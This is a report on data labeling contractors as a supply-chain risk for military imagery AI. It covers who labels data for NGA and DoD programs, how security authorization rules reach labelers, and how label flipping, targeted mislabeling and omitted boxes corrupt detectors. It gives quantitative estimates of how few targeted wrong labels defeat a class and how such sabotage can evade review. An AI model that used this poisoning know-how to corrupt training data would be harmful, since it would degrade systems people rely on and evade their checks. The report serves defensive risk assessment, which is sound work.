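# Data labeling contractors as a supply-chain risk for military AI

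## Why military AI depends on outside labelers, and which security rules reach them

Data labeling, or annotation, means adding to an example the answer a model should learn from it, such as a box marked "warship" on a satellite image. Military AI systems that search imagery learn from very large numbers of labeled examples. The U.S. armed forces and intelligence agencies buy many of these labels from labeling vendors, companies that manage the workers, called labelers, who produce them. Labelers may be employees of the vendor or a subcontractor, or they may be crowdsourced workers, whom a company recruits through an online platform, often in many countries, and pays by the task.

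A labeling vendor is a supplier, like the maker of a radar component, and it brings supply-chain risk. A labeler who deliberately mislabels images can change what a finished system does without touching its code or the images themselves. US federal security rules already require agencies to examine their suppliers, but the rules were developed around computer systems, and it is not immediately clear how they apply to a person drawing boxes on pictures.

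### What a label does in training

Suppose a program office, the government team that buys and manages a system, wants a model that finds ships in satellite images. It collects 100,000 images. Labelers draw a box around every ship and choose a class for it from a fixed list, with options such as warship, cargo ship and fishing boat. The box and the class together are the label. Training a model on examples that come with answers like these is called supervised learning.

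The detector is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program gives it an image, and the detector returns its own boxes with a probability for each class. A formula called the loss expresses the gap between that output and the label as a single number. The program calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce that number, changes them all slightly, and moves on to the next images. It usually goes through the whole collection many times.

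To see what a wrong label does, take one box and one question: warship or not. Let y be 1 if the label is "warship" and 0 if it is anything else, and let p be the detector's probability that the ship is a warship. The usual loss is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

and the correction to the detector's raw score (the number it converts into p) is proportional to y − p. Say the detector already gives a destroyer p = 0.9. With the right label the loss is about 0.11 and the correction is +0.1, a slight push upward. If a labeler has marked the destroyer as a cargo ship, the loss is about 2.30 and the correction is −0.9, which is nine times as strong and goes in the wrong direction. Nothing in the calculation separates the detector's mistakes from the labeler's.

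A single wrong label among thousands of correct ones has little effect on a detector, but consistent wrong labels on similar images can make it miss a target. For images that look alike, the loss is lowest when p, the detector's estimated probability that an image shows a warship, equals the share of those images labeled "warship". If labelers get 50 out of 1,000 images of one class of frigate wrong, p settles near 0.95 and the detector still raises an alarm. If they get 600 wrong, p settles near 0.4, and a detector with an alarm threshold of 0.5 misses that frigate but still finds other warships. Those 600 images are 0.6% of the collection. Real networks do not follow this arithmetic exactly, because what they learn about one ship affects how they classify similar ones, but it explains why a few wrong labels in one place can do more damage than many scattered at random. Entering wrong labels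 on purpose is called label flipping.

### Training labels and test labels

Before anyone relies on the detector, evaluators test it on images held back from training, which also need labels. They compare the detector's output with the labels and usually report recall, the share of labeled warships that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its warship alarms that match the labels.

A wrong training label changes the detector itself, while a wrong test label changes only its score, which may lead the buyer to reject a good detector or accept a bad one. The worst case is the same error in both sets. If the same labelers marked the frigate as a cargo ship in both, the detector classifies it as a cargo ship and the evaluators count that as a success. A test can expose corrupted training labels only if its own labels are right, and the surest way to achieve that is to have different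 people produce them.

Labeling vendors work on both training data and model testing. Maxar Intelligence, a satellite imagery company, won a contract in 2025 to detect aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars in satellite images for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes such imagery for US military and intelligence users. Taylor (2025) reported in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* that Maxar brought in Enabled Intelligence, a labeling vendor from Virginia, for model validation. This arrangement is not improper, but it means a program office has to ask who labeled the test images rather than assume that the test is independent of the training data.

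### What the government buys

NGA is also the largest visible buyer of labels. It runs Maven, which it took over from the US Department of Defense (DoD) in 2022. Maven applies AI to the output of reconnaissance sensors, mainly through computer vision (software that interprets images). According to NGA (2024), Maven's algorithms detect, track and classify objects and "rely heavily on robust data labeling".

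In July 2024, NGA gave Scale AI, a data and software company in San Francisco, a one-year, $24 million contract for Maven labels, according to the agency's *Contract Announcements*. This was a bridge contract, meant to last until a larger one, Sequoia, was ready. NGA awarded Sequoia to Enabled Intelligence on September 25, 2025, with a ceiling of $708.3 million. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* reports that NGA officials described it as the US government's largest AI labeling project to date. Sequoia serves Maven, other NGA programs, and other parts of DoD and the intelligence community, and it extends beyond images to models that process language.

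Under a contract of this type, the agency orders work as needed, and the ceiling is the most it can order, not what it has spent. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* gives the term as three years, with an option for four more. Spread evenly over all seven years, the ceiling comes to about $101 million a year, roughly four times the rate of the bridge contract, though the bridge contract served only Maven.

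Enabled Intelligence is small for a contract of this size. It opened in 2020 and had 150 employees in Virginia by October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026). At the ceiling rate, Sequoia alone would bring in over $670,000 a year for each of those employees, and not all of them label data. So either orders will stay well below the ceiling, or much of the work will go to staff outside Virginia, software or other companies. Washington Technology lists BAE Systems' US subsidiary, Vantor (the new name of Maxar Intelligence) and Whiteboard Federal as partners. In August 2026 the software company Seekr joined as a subcontractor across Enabled Intelligence's national security work. It is to build AI agents that speed up labeling and quality checks, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data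 Labeling for NGA*. It is therefore hard to tell from the name on the award who, or what software, assigns a given label.

Scale AI has a larger deal than its Maven contract, but only part of it is for labels. In May 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office raised the ceiling of a September 2025 agreement with the company from $100 million to $500 million. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) described the purpose as sifting through data and assisting in decisions. The company's own account, by Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, has four parts:

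- a system for building computer vision models, with labels from the company's center in St. Louis
- a platform for adapting and running generative AI models
- Donovan, a decision-support product for military and intelligence users
- short engineering projects

Harris does not say how the $500 million is divided among them, so the figure does not measure the labeling market. The deal matters to a security assessor because any DoD component can order any Scale product under it without a new competition. A labeling job can therefore begin as one line in a software order, and perhaps nobody will think to treat it as a purchase from a labeling vendor.

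Some labels come from NGA's own analysts. They record what they find in images, and the agency feeds their observations back into its AI systems, Rear Admiral Michael Baker said in June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. But NGA has also put out a labeling contract with a ceiling of $708 million, so it evidently does not expect its analysts to do all the labeling.

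### Leaked data and corrupted labels

A labeling vendor can harm a military program by leaking its data, or its labelers can corrupt the labels so that the program trains a detector that fails. Leaked images show what a military is watching, and a leaked list of classes shows what it hopes to find. Security specialists treat a leak as a loss of confidentiality and a corrupted label as a loss of integrity. A guide by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024), which writes the federal government's security standards, includes both terms, along with availability, in its definition of a security control.

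The familiar protections mostly guard against leaks. Harris offers Scale's products on DoD's unclassified, secret and top-secret networks, and Enabled Intelligence added secure facilities when it expanded its headquarters. These measures also help a little with integrity, because they limit who can label data and make it easier to find out who labeled it. But a cleared labeler working in a secure room on a classified network can still label a frigate as a cargo ship.

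Ordinary integrity tools, such as checksums and digital signatures, also can't detect a label that was wrong when the labeler saved it, because they check whether the file has changed since then, not whether its labels are correct. This report focuses on corrupted labels and discusses leaks only where the same measure protects against both.

### How a system gets permission to operate

Before a US federal agency puts a computer system into use, a senior official must formally accept the system's security risk. This decision is called an authorization to operate. Agencies reach it through the Risk Management Framework, which NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems* sets out in full. The framework has seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor.

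For the ship detector, the steps would run roughly as follows. After some preparation, the program office rates the system as low, moderate or high impact, based on how much damage would result if its information leaked, became wrong or became unavailable. The rating points to a baseline, a starting set of controls from SP 800-53, the federal catalog of security and privacy controls. The office adds and drops controls to suit the system and puts them into effect with its contractors. An assessor then checks that the controls are in place, operate as intended and produce the desired result. The official reads the findings and grants or refuses the authorization. Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use.

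Two families of controls in SP 800-53 matter most for labelers. The supply chain risk management family (SR) covers risks from the companies that supply a system's parts and services, and control SR-6 requires periodic reviews of those companies. The personnel security family (PS) covers screening people before they get access to a system and ending that access when they leave or change jobs.

Both families apply to a system, so they can miss labelers. A labeler usually works in the vendor's own software, months before the detector goes into service, and may never have an account on the system that the official authorizes. If the program office draws the system's boundary around the finished detector and its servers, an assessor can find every control in order without asking who labeled the images. The office can prevent this by documenting the labeling work early. MeriTalk's *NIST Updates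 System-Plan Guidance for Security, Privacy, Supply Chain Risk* reports that NIST's guidance on system plans, the documents that describe a system and its controls, now covers supply-chain risk along with security and privacy, so the plan is a natural place to name the labeling vendor and trace the path of the labels.

DoD is changing its version of the process. On September 24, 2025, the Department of War (2025) announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct and criticized the earlier framework for its static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments. The authorization to operate remains, but DoD wants to keep it current through continuous monitoring. A chart in the DoD Chief Information Officer's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* matches the new phases to the older steps.

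| Newer DoD phase | Older steps | Where a labeling vendor would come in |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorize, select | The office names the vendor as a supplier and chooses SR and PS controls |
| Build | Implement | The vendor delivers labels, and training uses them |
| Test | Assess | The assessor reviews the evidence about the vendor, and evaluators use the test labels |
| Onboard | Authorize | The official decides whether to accept the remaining risk from wrong labels |
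| Operations | Monitor | New labels for retraining go through the same checks |

By the time the assessor arrives, the detector has already been trained on the labels, so a bad finding about the vendor may mean relabeling the data and retraining the detector. Most inexpensive measures to protect the labels therefore have to be taken in the design phase.

It is unclear how far the newer construct has replaced the older framework. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported in late 2025 that the policy lacked detail and that a government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan. In July 2026, the DoD CIO's online library still listed DoD Instruction 8510.01, which covers the Risk Management Framework. Vendors will probably encounter terms from both.

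### "Super Intelligence" in federal documents

The names of the technology and the department have also changed. An executive order of September 29, 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so "SI" in a federal document covers an ordinary ship detector and does not imply superhuman ability. The order does not require agencies to change earlier regulations or contracts. It asks the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition within 60 days, which could change the term's scope if Congress adopts it.

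NIST is preparing overlays, which are selections of SP 800-53 controls adapted to particular kinds of AI system. They bear on labelers because NIST counts training and test data among the components to protect. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 20, 2026, and is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). The outline for predictive AI, the use case closest to a ship detector, keeps "AI" in its title. DoD has also used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. A search for the rules that apply to a labeling contract may therefore miss some of them unless it uses both the old and new names.

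## Tracing who labels the data

A program office cannot screen labelers or set contract terms for them until it knows who they are. Its first task is to identify all the people and software that can set or change a label, including those not named in the contract.

### The labeling chain

The chain starts with the program office and the prime contractor, the company responsible to the government for the whole job. The prime contractor may hire a labeling vendor, which may hire subcontractors. On Sequoia, the labeling vendor is the prime contractor. Labelers work on a platform, the software that hands out images and stores the labels. The platform may belong to the vendor or to an outside company. Reviewers check some of the labels and settle disagreements. In some projects, a model proposes a box and a class, and a person confirms or corrects them.

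| Link in the chain | What it can typically see | What it can change | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program office | The purpose, the images and the delivered labels | The class list and the instructions | Contract file, approved instructions |
| Prime contractor | The images and the delivered labels | The training file, for example by merging two classes | Processing scripts, file versions |
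| Labeling vendor | Images, labels and its workers' names | Who labels what, and any stored label | Staff lists, assignment logs |
| Subcontractor | The images it receives | Who does the work, and its own labels | Its own staff lists, which the vendor may not hold |
| Platform | Every task and account | Any stored label, through an administrator | Account names, times, edit history |
| Labeler | One image at a time, with instructions | The labels on assigned images | The submitted label |
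| Reviewer | Other people's labels | Any label under review | The correction, if the platform keeps both versions |
| Proposing model | The image | The box and class that the labeler starts from | Model version, proposal and confidence, if the platform saves them |

If the vendor delivers only the final labels, the program office never receives most of the information in the last column. It then cannot tell whether the model, the labeler or the reviewer mislabeled a destroyer as a cargo ship. To find out, it needs a history of each label that shows what the model proposed, what the labeler answered, every later change, and the account and time behind each step. Even that history identifies only an account, and the person using it may have borrowed the login or taken the job under a false identity.

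Reviewers can do disproportionate damage because they overwrite the work of many labelers. Maxar's job notice *Imagery Analyst (Data Annotation)* asks for someone to review, validate and correct labels on optical and radar images. For a similar role, Enabled Intelligence's *Geospatial Imagery Analysis SME* requires five years as an imagery analyst, an active Top Secret clearance and expert knowledge of which ships, aircraft and vehicles armed forces have. These requirements are sensible, but someone who meets them also knows which wrong labels would look like honest mistakes.

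Subcontractors are harder to trace because they can change during the contract. Another job notice, Scale AI's *Subcontracts Manager, Public Sector*, describes a manager who brings in new subcontractors, arranges their access to systems, handles staffing changes and passes security requirements down to them. Whoever does that job at a vendor probably has the most current record of who labels the data, and the program office should ask for it.

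### Project Maven and Figure Eight

In Maven's early days, some of the people who labeled its data did not know they were working on the project. Google was then helping DoD build software to sort drone video. The Intercept (2019) obtained emails showing that in October 2017 Google sent raw overhead images and labeling instructions to CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing company later renamed Figure Eight. Over the next month, engineers improved the instructions and the project began to show results.

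Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed the company's role in an interview in September 2018. He said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. He added that customers could show their names but most stayed anonymous. Former workers on the platform also said this was normal.

Internal emails and a named employee therefore provide good evidence for the central claim. The Intercept does not establish where the people who labeled Maven images lived or what they earned. It lists Venezuela, Indonesia, Russia and the United States as countries where Figure Eight had many users, and gives $1 an hour as the low end of pay on crowd-work sites in general. It reports no sabotage. The case shows that military images could reach anonymous workers through a single intermediary, which is enough reason to ask a vendor where its tasks go.

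Hiding the customer's name offers some protection, since a labeler who does not know that a task is military has less reason to sabotage it. But labelers can sometimes infer the purpose from the images. Kauffman (2026), in *Done Data Work?*, describes labeling satellite and aerial images on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, for a requester called GeoHIVE. For years she marked wildlife and solar panels. Then GeoHIVE asked her to mark border crossings, with footpaths and tire tracks in a desert as examples. She suspected that someone would use the labels to catch people, so she stopped, and she and other workers looked into GeoHIVE. Its owner, Maxar, had contracts with DoD and the Department of Homeland Security. Kauffman does not establish which customer ordered the task. Still, a worker who had the same suspicion and wanted to do harm could have stayed and entered wrong labels.

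Platforms also differ in what they reveal to labelers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) found that people doing a task on Toloka, another crowdsourcing platform, could see which company had commissioned it when it traced tasks to two Russian facial recognition companies. A program office that relies on anonymity should open a task from a labeler's account to see what it shows.

### Comparing sources of labor

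Public pay figures come mostly from job notices. National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *Imagery Analyst (Hiring Event)* (2026) covers government analysts, Scale AI's *Geospatial AI Trainer (Level 3)* lists the requirements for cleared contractor staff, and Enabled Intelligence's *Data Annotator Apprenticeship* covers staff who may not yet have a clearance. The crowd figures come from The Intercept and Kauffman. The machine figures, from *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), cover ordinary image collections and leave out the cost of human review. In the table, exposure means the chance that someone leaks the images or corrupts the labels without the program office knowing who did it. Entries without figures are general judgments.

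| Source of labor | Cost | Speed | Expertise | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government analysts | $57,736–$101,097 a year, about $28–$48 an hour | Slow, because they have other duties | High: a relevant degree or about four years' experience | Low: Top Secret clearance, polygraph |
| Cleared contractor staff | Usually above uncleared staff | Limited by the supply of cleared people | High: Scale AI asks for at least three years with optical and radar images | Low: clearance, work on site |
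| Screened domestic staff without clearances | $20–$24 an hour for an apprentice | Faster to hire | Learned on the job | Moderate: background check, work on site |
| Offshore employees | Usually below US pay | Quick to expand | Varies, often without military knowledge | High: distant supervision, foreign legal pressure |
| Crowdsourced workers | From about $1 an hour, or roughly 2 to 7 cents an image | Very fast | Mostly general | Highest: the buyer may never learn their names |
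| Machine labels with human review | $1.18, against $124,092.54 for human labels | 1.27 hours, against 6,703 | Depends on what the model learned | Fewer people, but one model affects every image |

The hourly amounts are wages, and a vendor's price must also cover managers, secure rooms and profit. The wage gap at the top of the table is fairly small. Enabled Intelligence's *Data Annotation Quality Control Analyst* offers $23 to $27 an hour, close to the $28 at which NGA's range begins. The main obstacle to using government analysts is probably that there are too few of them, so it makes sense to save them for work where a wrong label does the most harm, such as labeling test data and rare warship classes.

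A program can also mix sources. Crowd workers might answer only whether an unclassified image contains a ship, and cleared staff would then choose the ship's class. This saves expert time, but the crowd workers' decisions can still do harm. If one of them answers "no ship" for a frigate, the image never reaches the expert who would have recognized it.

### Machine-proposed labels

Machine labels are cheap enough that programs will probably use them wherever they can. The costs in the table differ by a factor of about 100,000. Judging by the accuracy per dollar that *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* reports, detectors trained on machine labels averaged about 0.38 on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.44 for those trained on human labels. *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants companies to help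 it use AI to tag data for its battle management system.

*Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation* (2026) tested a system in which models propose boxes around objects and people refine them. On DIOR, a public collection of overhead images, the system proposed up to 200 boxes per image. For 94.8% of the objects, at least one box matched the true one with an overlap of 0.5 or more (the shared area divided by the combined area), but only 74.9% had a match at 0.7 or more. People therefore had to draw about one box in 20 from scratch, tighten many others and discard the false ones. A labeler who only accepts or rejects proposals would never add the objects the system missed.

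People may not check every label a model proposes. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's uncertainty to direct human effort, and estimates large savings over fully manual labeling. This works well for accidental errors if the model is usually unsure when it is wrong. But if an attacker has corrupted the model so that it confidently labels a certain frigate as a cargo ship, those images would never reach a reviewer.

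Sending every image to a person helps only if the person examines it. Labelers paid by the task earn more by quickly accepting the labels a model proposes, so a record marked "human confirmed" may be weak evidence that anyone checked the image. The platform should save the proposed label, the model's confidence, whether the labeler changed anything and how long the image was open. The supply-chain map should also list the model as a supplier, along with whoever trained it and whoever can replace it with a new version.

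### Two current vendors

Enabled Intelligence does all its labeling in-house and sends none abroad, according to Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*. Its apprentices must be US citizens, work in its Virginia office, pass a background investigation and be eligible for at least a Secret clearance. This keeps the supply chain short and the people in it known. But Observer also reports that after winning Sequoia, the company doubled its workforce in the last week of October 2025 and doubled it again by early November, reaching more than 130 employees. If that total includes the new hires, which seems likely because the company had about 150 employees in Virginia a year later, roughly three-quarters of the staff had just arrived, so the labelers' tenure matters to a security assessor as well as their location.

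GovConWire's *NGA Selects Enabled Intelligence to Provide AI/ML Data Labeling Service* mentions unnamed "other partners" on Sequoia beyond the three that Washington Technology lists. Seekr, the subcontractor that joined in August 2026, provides AI agents for both labeling and quality checks. The agents are meant to maintain the 95% accuracy that Enabled Intelligence claims, according to Intelligence Community News' *Enabled Intelligence partners with Seekr on NGA, other IC contracts*. If the same software helps to make a label and then to check it, it may repeat its mistake, and the matching results would be taken as agreement. The 95% is also the companies' own figure, and because it is an average, it does not show whether the errors cluster in one class of ship.

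An earlier deal between Seekr and Enabled Intelligence may help with tracing. Lagonsin (2026), in *Seekr & Enabled Intelligence tie up on AI data scrutiny*, writes that their joint product should record everyone who handled the training data (a chain of custody) and link labels to identified workers. This record would meet a program office's needs if it also covered the software agents. The office should ask to see the record for a few labels it chooses before relying on it.

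Scale AI's labeling for the US government centers on St. Louis. According to the company's *Scale STL*, it has hired more than 200 people without AI experience and more than 50 mid-level geospatial analysts there, and has produced 100 million annotations for DoD. Some of its labeling jobs require an active security clearance. Scale AI's *US Public Sector* offers experts with clearances for "annotation strategies", but does not claim that every labeler has one.

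Scale AI also has a large commercial workforce. Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors, puts it at 240,000 people in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela. It says a subsidiary called Remotasks manages these workers and describes them as the workforce behind the company's Data Engine product. Scale AI (2025) says its $99 million Army research contract includes both image labeling and Data Engine. This is not evidence that overseas workers label Army images. But the product's name does not identify which workforce does the labeling, so the order has to specify it.

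The question will come up often, because data work is a substantial part of what the Pentagon buys from Scale AI. The first project under the company's September 2025 agreement was a $40.7 million commitment for AI-ready data, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025).

### Bought datasets and pretrained models

A program can know every labeler it pays and still depend on labels from people it has no contract with. This happens when it buys a finished dataset or starts from a pretrained model, one that has already learned from other data and needs only further training on the program's own images. Mistakes in those earlier labels can carry over into the program's detector.

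The Australian company Appen shows how little may be known about the people who label military data. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), a republished investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found that the US military awarded Appen $17 million in contracts for language projects between 2005 and 2020. One contract included the sale of a database of Somali telephone conversations with transcriptions, which serve as labels for training speech recognition systems. Appen recruited Somali speakers in Kenya, including one who worked from a refugee camp. Its platform hid even the project manager's name from him. A manager of Somali teams said that he did not always know why a client wanted the data.

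The reporters could not connect any worker's tasks to a particular military contract, so whether these workers labeled military data is unproven. But a buyer trying to trace a suspicious transcription to a person could have the same difficulty.

*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) treats training data, test data and models as parts of a supply chain and advises organizations to "Know Your Supplier" for each.

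For each bought dataset or pretrained model, the map should therefore list the seller, the exact version, who labeled the data and how the seller checked it. The labelers will often have to be listed as "unknown". The program can then have its own people relabel a sample, or choose another source. For a pretrained model, the program may not be able to get even a sample, because the developer may not release the training data. The same applies to any model that proposes labels.

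### An invented example: the ship-image program

The following program is an invented example that later sections also use. A program office has 500,000 unclassified commercial satellite images, each showing one ship, and wants to train a detector that recognizes warships. A prime contractor builds the detector and hires one labeling vendor. Of the 200 labelers, 140 are the vendor's employees in the United States and 60 work for its one overseas subcontractor. Each labeler handles 2,500 images, starting from the label a model proposes for each. Reviewers check a random 10% of the labeled images, and nobody rechecks the rest.

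The office's own analysts label a separate set of 10,000 test images. At one minute per image, this takes about 167 hours, or less than $10,000 in wages at NGA's rates.

| Who | What they decide | Images affected | Is one person's decision final? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program office | Approves the class list and instructions | 500,000 | No, two officials sign |
| Prime contractor's data engineer | Builds the training file | 500,000 | **Yes** |
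| Vendor's platform administrator | Assigns images and exports the labels | 500,000 | **Yes** |
| Vendor's lead labeler | Drafts instructions and settles disputes | Every disputed image | **Yes**, for disputes |
| Proposing model | Suggests a box and class | 500,000 | No, a labeler must confirm |
| 140 vendor labelers | Confirm or correct the proposals | 2,500 each | **Yes**, for about 2,250 each |
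| 7 vendor reviewers | Correct the sampled labels | 5,000 each | **Yes**, unless the labeler disputes it |
| 60 subcontractor labelers | Confirm or correct the proposals | 2,500 each | **Yes**, for about 2,250 each |
| 3 subcontractor reviewers | Correct the sampled labels | 5,000 each | **Yes**, the vendor does not recheck them |

For 450,000 of the 500,000 images, a single labeler's decision is final within the labeling operation. The platform administrator or the data engineer could still change any label in the collection afterward, and no second person checks either one's work.

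How much harm one labeler can do depends on how the administrator assigns the images. Suppose 5,000 images show one class of frigate. If the platform assigns images at random, each labeler gets about 25 of these. If reviewers correct every wrong label in their sample, more than 110 labelers would have to work together to leave over half of the frigates mislabeled. But the vendor may prefer to use the proposing model's guesses to send likely warships to specialists. If five specialists share the frigates equally, each gets 1,000, and three of them could leave 2,700 wrong labels after review, or 54% of the class. By the simple arithmetic for look-alike images, that is enough to make the detector miss that frigate.

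## How wrong labels change what a model does

The frigate example assumes that the saboteurs recognize the ship, receive enough images of it and agree on what to do with them. Most labelers are not in that position. Saboteurs with less access can't choose as precisely which labels to get wrong, so they can do less damage.

### What a labeler controls

Labelers control the labels on their assigned images but can't edit the images, add new ones or change the training code. In the ship-image program, each labeler sees only 0.5% of the images and doesn't choose which. Labelers usually don't know what kind of network the prime contractor will train, and one who sabotages labels may never find out whether it worked.

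Deliberate mislabeling can be hard to detect because honest labelers make mistakes too. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, argue that labels from crowdsourcing platforms contain so many ordinary errors that a colluding group could easily go unnoticed.

Security researchers use a threat model to describe what an attacker knows and can change. Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, assume a buyer who outsources only the labeling and audits the images, so the attacker can change only labels. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, also hide the training procedure from the attacker. But in both studies the attacker can search the whole dataset for the best labels to change. In the ship-image program, the platform administrator or the data engineer fits that description much better than a labeler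 does.

These attacks involve labels on images and similar data. Language models also learn from preference labels, which are judgments of which of two answers is better, and sabotaging those labels works differently.

### Random errors

Suppose each label has the same probability η of being wrong, whatever the image shows, and there are only two classes. Let R be a classifier's true error rate. The classifier disagrees with a label when the classifier is wrong and the label is right, or the other way around. The share of labels it disagrees with is therefore

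(1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier disagrees with 10% of them, and a classifier with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with 14%. Both look worse than they are, but the perfect one still looks better. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) shows that this ordering holds at any noise rate below 50%, so a training method that picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements can still find a good one.

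The price is that it needs more data. At 40% wrong labels, the gap between the same two classifiers shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1, and a small sample may not reveal it. Diochnos gives a number of examples m that is enough:

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 − 2η)²]

Here N is the number of candidate classifiers, ε is the error rate that the chosen classifier must stay below, and δ is the accepted chance of missing that target. Going from 10% to 40% wrong labels multiplies m by 16. The formula assumes that one of the candidates is perfect, and training a deep network is not a search through a fixed list. It is therefore a rough guide to how m changes with the share of wrong labels, not a way to calculate how large a military dataset must be.

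Honest mistakes aren't spread evenly, because a blurred or half-hidden ship is harder to label. A more realistic model, Massart noise, gives each image its own error probability, always below 50%, so correct labels still tend to outnumber wrong ones among images that look alike. But if an unclear instruction leads most labelers to mark frigates as cargo ships, more than half the labels on those images are wrong, and the honest mistake does the same damage as sabotage.

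### Why chosen errors do not cancel

As Diochnos defines the terms, a poisoning attacker can make a limited number of changes and chooses which examples to alter, whereas under noise, chance determines which labels can go wrong.

Malicious classification noise is an intermediate case, in which chance picks the examples and an adversary decides whether to flip each one's label. The number of examples that is enough to learn from under random noise is also enough here. If the adversary flips every label it can, the result is just random noise. Each time it leaves one of those labels correct instead, the perfect classifier disagrees with one fewer label. No bad classifier can gain more than that, so the perfect one still disagrees with fewer labels than any bad one.

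Random assignment protects the frigate in the ship-image program because labelers can't choose which images they label. If 20 of the 200 labelers collude, they control about 10% of the images, selected at random.

An attacker who picks which examples to mislabel needs relatively few. Diochnos constructs a case in which the training method gives each group of similar examples the label that most of them carry. To push the error rate up to ε, the attacker chooses groups that make up slightly more than ε of the data and flips just over half the labels in each, which amounts to slightly more than ε/2 of all labels. Little more than 5% wrong labels can therefore prevent a buyer from getting an error rate below 10%, although the best classifier would still rank first if 5% of labels were wrong at random. The construction uses strings of zeros and ones, not images, but the same majority rule made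 the detector miss the frigate.

### Flipping between two classes

The crudest deliberate attack is to relabel examples of one class as another indiscriminately. Suppose saboteurs label a share f of all warships as cargo ships and leave the labels on cargo ships alone. If a model trained on the correct labels would give a ship a probability p of being a warship, a model trained on the altered labels would give it about p(1 − f).

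With f = 0.2, the detector's probability for a clear warship drops from nearly 1 to about 0.8, which still raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. A blurred ship that should have received 0.6 gets 0.48 and raises no alarm. The detector therefore misses the hard cases first, and it misses clear warships only when f exceeds one half. If the program office knew about the flipping, it could undo much of the damage by lowering the threshold to 0.4, because the flipping scales every probability by the same factor.

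This attack takes a lot of work. If 50,000 of the 500,000 images show warships, hiding the clear ones takes more than 25,000 wrong labels. The attack is also easy to notice if the test labels are right. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoning attacks on military object detectors, points out that extensive testing would reveal a detector that fails completely on one class.

### Targeted mislabeling

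A more careful saboteur flips labels only for chosen objects or situations, such as one class of frigate or warships in one harbor. The number of wrong labels needed then depends mainly on how many similar images the collection contains, and much less on its total size. Targeting the frigate takes just over 2,500 wrong labels, a tenth of what the attack on all warships requires.

Rare objects are the easiest targets. If the collection has only 40 images of a new type of landing ship, 21 wrong labels give the wrong class a majority. A specialist who receives all the unusual vessels could enter those 21 labels in less than half an hour. Random assignment would spread the 40 images across almost 40 people.

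An attacker who cares about a single decision may need to change even fewer labels. Gupta and colleagues studied linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight, add the results and decide based on whether the total is positive or negative. They define robustness as the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits the altered labels and gives the attacker's answer for one chosen test case. In a collection of handwritten digits, they found a zero that such a classifier could label a four if an attacker changed just two of the thousands of training labels.

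That digit is an extreme case. Across 15 public datasets, Gupta and colleagues report average robustness as low as 3%, which would be 150 labels in a set of 5,000 examples. Computing robustness exactly is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every large dataset, and they calculate a lower and an upper bound instead. Their definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and ordinary training may produce a different one. They did find, however, that exceeding the bounds significantly affected how the test case was classified.

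For a labeler, the greater obstacle is getting the right images. With random assignment in the ship-image program, a labeler who receives 0.5% of the data has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of getting two particular images. Other pairs might also work, but the labeler couldn't identify them from that share of the data.

### Missed objects and misplaced boxes

A detector has to find objects as well as classify them, and *AutoDetect* treats the two tasks as separate targets for an attacker. A labeler can interfere with how the detector finds objects by leaving out bounding boxes or putting them in the wrong place.

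Training generally treats an area without a box as background, so leaving a destroyer unboxed pushes the detector in the wrong direction as strongly as labeling it "cargo ship" would. A deliberate omission is easy to excuse because tired labelers also overlook small ships. It may also leave less evidence. The platform can record when a labeler deletes a correct box that a model proposed, but there is nothing to record when the labeler ignores a ship that the model missed.

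As with wrong classes, random errors in box position partly cancel, but consistent ones don't. Some training formulas penalize the square of the distance between the predicted box and the labeled one, which makes the average of the labeled positions the best prediction for similar ships. Random shifts in all directions average out to almost nothing, but if 30% of the boxes are 20 pixels too far east, the prediction moves 6 pixels east. Other formulas penalize the distance itself, which makes the median the best prediction. The median stays close to the correct position until about half of the boxes are shifted.

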